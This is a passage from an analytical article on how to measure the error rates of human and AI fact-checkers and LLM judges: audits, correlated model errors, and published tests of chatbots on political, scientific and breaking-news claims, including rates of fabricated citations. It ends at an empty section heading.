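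High agreement between annotators also doesn't prove that their labels are accurate, particularly after they have discussed them. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label about 8,800 items from the work of AI research agents. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 before discussion and 1.0 afterward. The discussion probably fixed some slips, but agreement of 1.0 shows only that the annotators settled every dispute. Any mistakes they both made from the start would still count as agreement.

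### Testing annotators with known answers

One way to measure annotators' errors is to hide claims with known answers among the claims they check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues did this in *DeepFact* (2026) with claims from "deep research" reports, which AI agents compile from scientific literature. The annotators were doctoral students with publications in the field, and each judged reports on questions they had posed themselves. They knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

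The test set contains 143 claims with known answers. For 120 of them, the researchers took a sentence from a report and inserted an error, such as a misattributed source, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualifier. They based these alterations on errors they had seen in real reports. The other 23 were narrow claims that a language model and then a person had confirmed against the cited source. Inserting errors produces reliable labels with little work, because confirming that an alteration made a sentence wrong is much easier than checking an unfamiliar claim from scratch.

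The specialists labeled only 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). An annotator who called everything unsupported would have scored 84%, so this figure is hard to interpret without separate rates for supported and altered claims. The specialists caught 64 of the 120 altered claims if they were right on all 23 supported ones, and 87 if they were wrong on all 23. They therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the inserted errors, which is a lot for people working in their own field.

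Huang and colleagues conclude that specialists are better at settling disputes than at labelling claims on their own. Their procedure, audit-then-score, starts with the specialists' labels. A fact-checking system then judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its verdict with evidence, and a specialist compares that evidence with the reasons for the existing label. If the system's case is stronger, the label changes. The system is then scored against the revised labels, and the next system goes through the same process.

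The specialists' labels were right on 80.4% of the known-answer claims after the first such audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third, with a stronger system each time. The audits were much quicker than the first round, which took about two thirds of the specialists' time.

### Whether auditors adopt the machine's errors

An auditor who reads a confident machine verdict might simply accept it. Huang and colleagues published figures that help to test this. Converted from percentages to claims, they match the first audit:

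| Specialist alone | Machine | Specialist after the audit | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

On 23 claims, the specialist had been right and the machine was wrong. The specialist switched to the machine's wrong verdict on four of them, or 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The audit also corrected 32 wrong labels, so it clearly improved the labels overall.

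The last row shows the bigger weakness. The specialist and the machine were both wrong on 16 claims, and the audit corrected none of them because the two verdicts agreed. They make up 16 of the 28 errors left after the audit.

If the specialists' and the machine's errors had been independent, they would have coincided on about 15 claims, so the actual 16 is very close to chance. That is a good result, but altered claims are an easy test of independence. A person inserted these errors, so a language model is not especially likely to accept them. When a model writes a false sentence itself, a checker trained on similar text may well make the same mistake. The improvement from 60.8% to 90.9% may therefore overstate how much the labels improved on natural errors. Altered claims show how well annotators detect the kinds of errors that were inserted, and the 23 supported ones are too few to give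 a precise rate of wrongly rejected claims.

Repeated audits can also bias a benchmark towards the systems used in them. The second and third audits both used DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker. On the final labels, the version based on GPT-4.1 scored 83.4%, against 69.1% for the best rival using the same model. That rival was not used to challenge the labels, so some of the verdicts counted as its errors could be correct. The 14-point gap is probably too large for this to explain fully. Huang and colleagues recognise the risk and plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

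### Why auditing only disagreements is not enough

In the best-known audit of this kind, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared SAFE, their search-based checker, with human labels for about 16,000 facts from biographies. SAFE matched 72% of the labels. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 and the human annotators right in 19. Many people used this result to argue that language models can check facts better than paid annotators. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the annotators had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web.

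SAFE's accuracy was 72 + 0.76 × 28 = 93% if every label on which it and the annotators agreed was right. Nobody had checked those labels, and if one in ten was wrong, its accuracy would be 86%.

An audit that covers only disagreements can raise a checker's measured accuracy but not lower it, because apparent errors may be reclassified as successes while apparent successes go unexamined. The resulting accuracy is therefore an upper limit. One example is a test of DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, in which the checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the evidence supplied with the label did not justify it. Specialists examined the other 17 and could decide ten, four of them in the checker's favor. Huang and colleagues applied that proportion to all 17, which raised the estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. They did not examine the 159 agreements.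 By their own estimate, about 19 of the 29 disputed labels were wrong, so it would be surprising if all the undisputed ones were right.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the agreements too, and to reweight the results as with claims sampled by verdict. This takes a fair number of labels, because even if a person rereads 100 agreements and finds no mistakes, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of shared errors still extends to 3.7%.

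### Estimating error rates without labels

Sometimes there are no trusted labels, only the verdicts of several checkers. Their disagreements still set a minimum for their errors if each claim has a single correct rating, because two different ratings can't both be right. In the study by Lenz, all five models agreed on 365 claims. One model dissented on 246, two dissented on 274, and no rating had a majority on the remaining 112. Claims in the last three groups have at least one, two and three wrong ratings each, respectively. That adds up to at least 1,130 of the 4,985 ratings, or 23%. Many of the disagreements are by a single step, such as "true" against "mostly true". Disagreement doesn't set a maximum, since all five models could be wrong about the same claim.

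Estimating checkers' error rates without reliable reference labels requires an assumption about how their errors are related. Latent-class models, which statisticians developed largely for medical tests that have no definitive answer to compare with, usually assume conditional independence. This means that among true claims, one checker's mistake does not make another's more or less likely, and the same holds among false claims.

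Whether this assumption is enough depends on the number of unknowns. Each checker has two, *a* and *r*, and each set of claims has one, the truth share θ. Two checkers can produce four combinations of accept and reject, whose shares add up to 100%, so they provide three independent figures. Three checkers can produce eight combinations, which provide seven independent figures.

| Available verdicts | Unknowns | Observed figures |
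| --- | --- | --- |
| Two checkers, one set of claims | 5 | 3 |
| Three checkers, one set of claims | 7 | 7 |
| Two checkers, two sets of claims | 6 | 6 |

Two checkers and one set of claims do not provide enough information, but adding either a third checker or a second set of claims does. Even then, swapping "true" and "false" throughout would leave the observed figures unchanged, so one also has to assume that the checkers are better than chance (J above 0).

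A simplified case shows where the information comes from. Suppose that each of three checkers errs equally often on true and false claims, so that a = r = e. For any two of them, let m be the share of claims on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, m = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). The three pairs give three such equations, and combining them isolates one checker:

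(1 − 2e₁)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

For example, checkers with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% disagree on 14%, 23% and 26% of claims, which gives m values of 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Without any information about which claims are true, the formula gives 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, whose square root is 0.9, so e₁ is 5%.

In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published the version with two checkers and two sets of claims. It also requires that the share of true claims differ between the sets, because otherwise the second set repeats the information in the first. The checkers' error rates must be the same in both sets. Meeting the first requirement can make the second harder to meet. Claims from a careful speaker and a careless one would differ in how often they are true, but the two speakers probably also talk about different things in different ways, which affects how hard their claims are to check. *Transport-Safe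 Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one AI agent to another. Hui and Walter's method would fail on Fiedler's biology test, where a judge rejected far more of one model's correct answers than of another's.

One can also ask a single model about each claim several times. With three answers per claim, the shares of claims with zero, one, two and three acceptances must add up to 1, so they provide three independent figures for three unknowns. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses this approach and shows that the basic statistical model works whenever J is above 0. A majority vote over the repeated answers has a stricter requirement, that the model be right more than half the time on true claims and more than half the time on false ones. The smallest model in the study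 accepted 79% of the items it should have rejected, so a majority vote would make its false acceptances more frequent. But repeated answers are hardly independent. If a model accepts a false claim every time, its answers alone can't distinguish that claim from a true one. The study therefore also uses a version of the statistical model in which the chance of an error varies from claim to claim.

### How shared errors mislead the estimate

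Suppose two checkers each err on 10% of claims and share half of their errors. They are both wrong on 5% of claims, and each is wrong alone on another 5%, so they disagree on 10%. Someone who assumes that the errors are independent and equally frequent would estimate each checker's error rate, e, by solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.10. This gives e = 5.3%, about half the true rate. If the checkers shared all their errors, they would never disagree, and the same calculation would give an error rate of zero.

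Adding an independent third checker does not help. Suppose that it also errs on 10% of claims. It disagrees with each of the others on 18%, and the three-checker formula gives these estimates:

| Checker | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, shares errors with the second | 10% | 5.3% |
| Second, shares errors with the first | 10% | 5.3% |
| Third, independent | 10% | 14.2% |

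The three checkers are equally accurate, but the model counts agreement between the first two as evidence that they are right and treats the third's disagreements as errors. The fit doesn't reveal this mistake, because the model has as many unknowns as observed figures and so fits the data perfectly. A fourth checker would provide 15 figures for nine unknowns, and the extra figures could reveal some kinds of dependence between checkers.

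For two equally accurate checkers, the general relationship is simple. If they disagree on a share d of the claims, and a share s of each one's errors coincides with the other's, then

e = d / [2(1 − s)]

If the two checkers disagree 10% of the time (d = 10%), the error rate is 5% if none of their errors coincide, 10% if half do and 20% if three quarters do. We can calculate d from the checkers' verdicts, but not s, the share of errors that coincide. An estimate made without labels should therefore give a range of error rates for plausible values of s.

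### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives reasons to expect a high s among language models, which learn from overlapping text, have similar architectures and often receive the same prompts. Measurements mostly confirm that s is high, though few of them involve fact-checking.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine models gave as much information as 9/(1 + 8 ×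 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges.

When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, but it would have been right more than 99.9% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94%. Weighting by accuracy and Dawid–Skene, the standard latent-class method for combining several annotators, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent performance in any of the datasets. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguity, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the models also shared a bias, wrongly reporting a contradiction in about half of their unanimous errors.

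More accurate models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this for several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern when GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with about 0.2 for much weaker open models. Two of these models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, which means they share roughly 60% of their errors. Estimating their error rates from their disagreements alone, assuming independent errors, would give just over 3% instead of 8%. Using models from different companies did not help, because their errors were about as correlated as those of models from one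 company.

But wrong reference labels could explain some of these results. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the answer right appears to make the same mistake. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that each judge is wrong on 4% of pairs, independently of the labels and of the other judges. Each judge will then seem to be wrong on 7.7% of pairs, with an error correlation of 0.46, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured. When they flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation barely changed, but they report this for the weak models, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels make little difference. Checking whether wrong labels explain the correlation for the strongest models would require rereading the pairs on which all three judges contradict the label. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, such rereading found that the label was wrong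 more often than the model.

The most direct evidence on fact-checking comes from Pavlíček and colleagues, who tested a "Tribunal" in which a model argues for and against a claim with quotations from the evidence, and an auditor decides which quotations to admit. In an early version, one small model played every role. The Tribunal reached a verdict on 50 of 100 claims and was wrong on 22 of those. The same model acting alone as a simple judge was wrong on 25 of the 50, including all 22 that the Tribunal got wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 11. In the later study with 300 claims, replacing the auditor with a model from a different family did not make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the judge's.

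Checkers that work in different ways share fewer errors. *Theoria* (2026) compares a verifier that examines each step of an argument with two that judge the argument as a whole, and finds that the two kinds make largely different errors. Requiring the step-by-step verifier and one of the others to agree raised precision by 4–5 points, to 95–96%, but left more than half of the cases undecided. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) pairs language models with a smaller model trained only to judge whether one text supports another. For each language model, the smaller model was right on 153 to 190 claims that the language model got wrong. Yet a rule that answered "not enough evidence" whenever the two disagreed made the results worse, because the smaller model was wrong far more often than the language models.

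Hossain and colleagues also found a low correlation, only 0.07, between the errors of strong judges and those of weak ones. A mixed panel of eleven judges was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges from different companies. A weak checker that makes different errors may therefore make a vote less accurate but still be useful for estimating error rates, where independence matters more than accuracy. It does have to be clearly better than chance, and the low correlation first has to be confirmed on some claims with trusted labels.

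## Measured error rates of current fact-checkers

Few published tests give both the false acceptance rate *a* and the false rejection rate *r*. Most report accuracy, and some use only false claims, which leaves *r* unknown. Readers can often roughly estimate the missing rate from the published counts, and that estimate sometimes changes how the headline figure should be interpreted.

### Political claims

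*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The newest models date from March 2025. For each claim, a model had to pick one of PolitiFact's six ratings or abstain. In the basic condition, it saw only the claim and the name of whoever made it, though some models could also search the web. In another condition, it received the summaries most similar to the claim from a database of about 24,000 PolitiFact articles.

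The table shows how often five of the models gave the same rating as PolitiFact. The last column shows the results when the models had six summaries and no web search.

| Model | Claim only | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | Not tested | 85% |
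| o1, a reasoning model | 42% | Not tested | 87% |

PolitiFact rated 31% of the claims "false", so a program that always answered "false" would have beaten three of these models when they had only the claim. Reasoning helped o1, but the gain across the reasoning models was small, and one did slightly worse than its standard version.

The models' high accuracy with the summaries is hard to interpret because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of the claims, the six summaries included the one for the matching article, so a model only had to recognise it and copy the rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can turn good evidence into correct labels, but their experiment can't separate that ability from copying. Separating the two would require summaries without the verdicts.

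Web search has a milder form of the same problem. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The 77% for GPT-4o is therefore a fair estimate for old rumours that somebody has already checked, but probably too high for new claims. Gemini almost never cited anything, and search did not help it.

With the summaries, most of the remaining failures were abstentions. DeepSeek-V3 matched 85% of the ratings overall, and was right about 97% of the time when it gave a rating. However, the models often gave a rating when the matching summary was missing, and many of their abstentions came when it was there.

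DeVerna and colleagues' best set-up, GPT-4o with both search and summaries, matched 92% of the ratings. They break down its results by rating, and if "true" and "mostly true" count as true, the breakdown implies that *a* was at most about 1% and *r* at most about 5%. These error rates are excellent for a checker that had usually been given the answer. GPT-4o correctly rated only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims, but it probably rated most of the others "false", which counts as correct if the only choices are accept and reject. The paper has no such breakdown for GPT-4o with search alone, which is closer to what a member of the public would use.

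### Breaking news and images

Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested how chatbots handle claims before a fact-check exists. Just before publishing an article, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They ask again after publication.

In the first five months, Full Fact found 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. An error rate can't be calculated from this list because Full Fact does not give the number of answers it collected. The number of wrong answers also differs from 39, because one entry in the list can cover several models. For example, a single entry covers Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all classified a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real.

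Of the 33 early entries, 27 concern images or videos. Most are false acceptances, such as Grok's statement that an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances showed a real arson attack in London. Some are false rejections, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's statement that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated, which it repeated after Full Fact published its article. Other models corrected themselves using the published fact-checks. Grok withdrew an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

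Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its public website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its own test only after Full Fact had contacted it, presumably when the fact-checks were already online. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. This objection is stronger, because a model that cannot open a link has to guess what the picture shows. The trial may therefore measure how readily chatbots guess more than how well they recognise fakes, though users who paste in links would get the same kind of guess.

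Chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR compared the chatbots' answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks.

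That puts *a* at 25% or less, since some of the other answers may have cast doubt on the story without debunking it. It doesn't measure *r*, because every story was false and a chatbot that denied everything would have had a perfect score. Thirty questions are also too few to rank chatbots. If a chatbot debunked 75% of the stories, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 57% to 87%.

NPR's comparison of chatbots with ordinary search may be more useful than the rate itself. Chatbots let false stories pass unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, and the AI summaries that search engines show above their results did so most often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most.

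More elaborate systems may do much better on images than a chatbot with a link. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes an agent he built that checked 82 photos from X overnight in November 2026. One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox edition came out in 2005.

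Caulfield's enthusiastic account is one practitioner's report on his own tool, with examples he chose. He gives no count of errors and says a person still has to validate the checks. The agent could not read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-generated images, so he added that test to a couple of checks by hand. Even if all 82 verdicts were right, the upper end of the Wilson interval for the error rate would be 4.5%.

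### Answers that change from day to day

These tests mostly record one answer per question, at one point in time. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the first report from a separate benchmark, covers chatbots' daily answers to the same 22 questions over ten weeks. The questions range from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID, and people marked the answers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects.

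But some answers changed even though the facts had not. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples. When asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 15 September, DeepSeek said Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

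A calculation that looks careful can also produce an error. On 4 August, Gemini's answer for the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026 was 12,210. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August.

These lapses occurred in answers to questions, but they would also produce wrong verdicts on claims. A checker that still treats Starmer as prime minister will reject a true claim about Prime Minister Burnham. If it makes this mistake only on some days, its error rate may vary from day to day.

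### Scientific claims

Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues measured this instability on a larger scale in *Unstable Intelligence*. They took 719 hypotheses from published business research and asked ChatGPT whether the research had supported each one, repeating every prompt ten times. GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, and GPT-5 mini 80% in 2025. News reports sometimes describe the material differently. HealthDay (2026), for instance, presents the study as a test of scientific and medical claims.

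GPT-5 mini was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. If these count as false claims, *a* is about 84%.

The two figures together imply that at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported. Otherwise GPT-5 mini could not have reached 80% overall, even by accepting every supported hypothesis. A program that accepted every hypothesis would therefore have scored at least 76%, and it would have beaten GPT-5 mini if GPT-5 mini rejected more than about 4% of the supported ones.

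Cicek and colleagues adjust for guessing by assuming that a guesser would score 50%, which lowers a score of 80% to 60%. That adjustment is too generous when most of the hypotheses are supported. Youden's index J is at most 0.16, so the verdicts gave very little information about which hypotheses had failed.

ChatGPT's consistency was also poor. Washington State University's press release *AI gets a D* reports 73% consistency, and according to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT gave at least one wrong answer in ten tries on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. If it was right all ten times on 73% of the hypotheses, only about a quarter of its answers on the rest were correct. A majority vote over the ten answers would then have been wrong on most of those hypotheses, so asking repeatedly would reveal some errors but correct few.

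The reference is also less reliable than a fact-checker's ruling. A study that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one, so an unsupported hypothesis can still be true. In effect, ChatGPT had to predict a particular paper's result. GPT-5 mini was also a small model, so its performance is weak evidence of how a larger model would do with access to the paper.

### AI-written text

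The best recent evidence on text written by language models is an audit of VeriScore, which extracts verifiable claims and checks them against search results. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) did the audit as part of a study of training methods, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They drew 300 claims from answers by six versions of Llama 3.1 8B, 200 from biographies and 100 from answers to general requests for facts.

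Two of the researchers judged each claim without seeing VeriScore's verdict, using up to ten search results and none of their own knowledge. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both judged. VeriScore was right on 84% of the 203 claims where they agreed. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted, but on only 65% of those it rejected.

These last two figures are shares of verdicts, like the 53% in the 1,000-claim example, so converting them to *a* and *r* takes two steps.

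The published percentages imply that VeriScore accepted about 122 of the 203 claims and rejected about 81. About four of the acceptances and 28 of the rejections were wrong. In this sample, then, VeriScore accepted about 7% of the claims it should have rejected (*a*) and rejected about 19% of the claims it should have accepted (*r*).

But the sample contained similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims by design, so the second step is to reweight it. In biographies by the untrained version of Llama, VeriScore accepted about 43% of the claims. If 97% and 65% hold there too, the estimates become:

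| Quantity | In the audited sample | Reweighted to the biographies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False acceptance rate, *a* | 7% | 3% |
| False rejection rate, *r* | 19% | 32% |
| Share of claims that the evidence supports | 72% | 62% |

VeriScore would therefore score these biographies at 43% when the evidence supports 62% of their claims. This estimate is rough because the calculation ignores that the audit also balanced claims by relevance, and because the claims on which the two researchers disagreed were probably harder.

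The audit also used "true" narrowly. If the search found nothing to settle a claim, the audit counted the claim as unsupported and scored a rejection as correct, even if the claim was in fact true. *r* would be higher if it were measured against the truth.

Amatya and colleagues checked the biography claims a second time, using the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The average share of supported claims per biography fell by about 20 percentage points, from 35% to 14% for the untrained model. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Two of the trained models that had scored below the untrained one now scored above it. Both checks used the same claims and the same verifying model, so the whole difference came from the choice of evidence.

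The extraction step also adds noise. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers. The audit covers only claims that VeriScore had extracted, and both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

Short answers are easier to grade because a reference answer exists, but the choice of grader still affects the result. Amatya and colleagues graded answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with GPT-4o and then with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Switching graders changed up to a third of the labels for some systems.

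### Why these rates have no meaningful average

The following table contains the error rates that the published figures allow.

| Test | What it counts | *a* | *r* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-4o with search and summaries | Claims that PolitiFact had rated | Up to 1% | Up to 5% |
| NPR, average of several chatbots | Questions based on a false story | Up to 25% | Not measured |
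| *Unstable Intelligence*, GPT-5 mini | Hypotheses from business research | 84% | Not known |
| Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore | Claims in AI-written biographies | About 3% | About 32% |

The third column averages about 28%, but the tests differ too much for that figure to describe any one checker or set of claims. GPT-4o had usually seen PolitiFact's answer, while GPT-5 mini had to predict the result of a study. In the first test, a claim counted as false if PolitiFact had called it false, but in the last, a claim counted as false if ten search results did not support it.

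The table excludes other tests because they score whole answers rather than individual claims. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI, a start-up that put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. If each answer made ten claims and the errors were independent, 4.4% of claims would contain an error. At the same rate per claim, longer answers would be more likely to contain at least one error.

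Accuracy can't be averaged across tests either, because it depends on the share of claims that are true. A checker that accepted every claim would score at least 76% on the hypotheses but only about 25% on the PolitiFact claims. Estimating how often a checker will be wrong on new material requires either finding the test with the most similar claims, evidence and reference labels, or labeling a sample of the new material.

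### Recency, topic and language

Error rates can differ widely between kinds of question within a single test. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that, in Forum AI's test, the four chatbots made errors on 26% of questions about long-settled matters and 44% of questions about breaking news. They made errors on 27% of questions about the economy, prices and tariffs, and 45% of questions about Iran and war powers.

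Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from subject experts. If that grader is also less reliable on breaking news, grading mistakes could explain some of the 18-point gap. It is still plausible that fact-checkers are less accurate on breaking news, and Full Fact's trial also suggests this. By contrast, DeVerna and colleagues found that accuracy hardly varied with the year of the claim. All of their claims were old enough for a fact-check to exist, which suggests that a claim's age matters mainly because reliable pages about it take time to appear.

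Local rules are another weak point. Full Fact found in its benchmark that several chatbots gave one answer for the whole of the United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. The ODI, a British research institute, tested 11 models on questions drawn from a set of more than 22,000 about public services, and also found that quality varied widely from question to question. A model with a low average error rate can still give someone in Wales the answer for England.

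There is less evidence on how errors vary by language. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news, and found that the assistants routinely misrepresented news in all 14 languages. The problem is therefore not confined to small languages, though it may still be worse in some languages than in others.

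NPR also describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom and attribute it to state influence over the text available in those languages. A checker that relies on such text might accept a government's false claims more often in that country's language. NPR's test was entirely in English, so its 25% can't be applied to Chinese or Russian.

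### Political side

The most specific figures on errors by political side come from Just Facts, an American organisation whose president, Jim Agresti, set out to measure how often chatbots spread political falsehoods. Just Facts asked each of four chatbots 100 questions designed to draw it into accepting false claims associated with the left or the right, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują*, a Polish news report in Rzeczpospolita.

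| Chatbot | Correct on falsehoods associated with the right | Correct on falsehoods associated with the left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

If all four chatbots got the same hundred questions, and each question was about either the right's falsehoods or the left's, these percentages are possible only if 33 questions were about the right's and 67 about the left's. On that split, each chatbot answered between 80 and 84 questions correctly, so they differ much more in which side's falsehoods they get wrong than in how often they are wrong. With so few questions, Claude's 10-point gap and Grok's 11-point gap could easily be chance. Just Facts reports that ChatGPT's 19-point gap is statistically significant.

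The results also depend on Just Facts' judgment of which claims are false. The questions cover abortion, gun ownership, climate change and COVID-19, topics on which the two sides often dispute the facts. *Artificial Ignorance* (2026), which appears to be Just Facts' own account of the study, was published by Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science. A reader who rejects some of Just Facts' reference answers has reason to distrust the gaps too.

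Two findings are less sensitive to this. Grok's gap runs the opposite way on the same questions, so the left's falsehoods weren't simply harder to spot. Also, 104 of the 419 sources the chatbots cited were web pages that did not exist, which anyone can confirm whatever their politics.

Forum AI reports a similar pattern. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave biased answers, they leaned left, while Grok mostly leaned right. Forum AI used a different method, but it too did its own grading. Its co-founder, Campbell Brown, argues that outside companies should do this kind of evaluation, so the company has a commercial interest in finding faults.

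The closest thing to an independent academic test is the work of DeVerna and colleagues, partly funded by the Knight Foundation and the Institute for Humane Studies, which promotes classical liberal ideas. They judged a website's leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared it on Twitter, and found that the sites GPT-4o's search versions cited leaned left, even without PolitiFact. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the cited sources "generally credible", according to Stanford University's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. An accurate left-leaning source need not lead to a wrong verdict, so the finding does not establish that errors fall more heavily on one side.

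To establish that, a test would need true claims from both sides as well as false ones. ChatGPT's 94% on the right's falsehoods could come from accurate information about those subjects. It could also come from a tendency to reject whatever sounds right-wing, which would raise its score on a test made up of falsehoods but would also make it wrongly reject many true claims from the right.

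## Turning verdicts into a score for comparing speakers or systems

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, make claims that are 90% and 80% true. For both, the checker accepts 20% of false claims (a) and rejects 10% of true ones (r), so J = 1 − a − r = 0.70. If a share θ of a speaker's claims are true, the checker accepts a share a + Jθ of that speaker's claims, so Alice scores 0.83 and Bob scores 0.76. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from ten points to seven because it is multiplied by J. If the checker wrongly rejects a larger share of one speaker's true claims than of the other's, it can rank the less truthful speaker first.

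Now suppose the checker rejects 20% of Alice's true claims, perhaps because she talks about local matters that few websites cover. Out of every 100 claims she makes, it accepts 72 of the 90 true ones and 2 of the 10 false ones. Her score is 0.74, and she falls behind Bob.

### When the order survives

If both speakers face the same error rates, the expected difference between their scores is J(θ₁ − θ₂). As long as J is above 0, the more truthful speaker has the higher expected score, however bad the checker is. If the error rates differ, the expected difference is

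p₁ − p₂ = J₂(θ₁ − θ₂) + (a₁ − a₂)(1 − θ₁) − (r₁ − r₂)θ₁

where 1 stands for Alice and 2 for Bob. In the example this is 0.07 + 0 − 0.09 = −0.02. The order reverses once r is about 8 points higher for Alice than for Bob. Differences in a matter much less here, because few of the claims are false. The checker would have to accept 55% of Bob's false claims, instead of 20%, before he caught up with Alice that way.

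Collecting more claims makes the wrong ranking more likely. Bob ranks ahead about 60% of the time with 100 claims per speaker, 84% of the time with 1,000, and nearly always with 10,000.

This kind of reversal happened in Fiedler's biology test, where the judge's scores put Qwen ahead of Gemma although Gemma was more accurate.

Uneven errors can also produce the right gap by accident. On law questions, Fiedler reports true accuracies of 33% for Gemma and 31% for Qwen. The same judge scored them at 72% and 70%, so the gap was almost exactly right even though both scores were more than twice the true accuracy. J was only about 0.16, so equal error rates would have shrunk the gap from 2.6 points to 0.4, but the judge was more lenient with Gemma, which made up the difference. Someone who checked only the gap would have thought the judge was accurate.

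### How many claims a comparison needs

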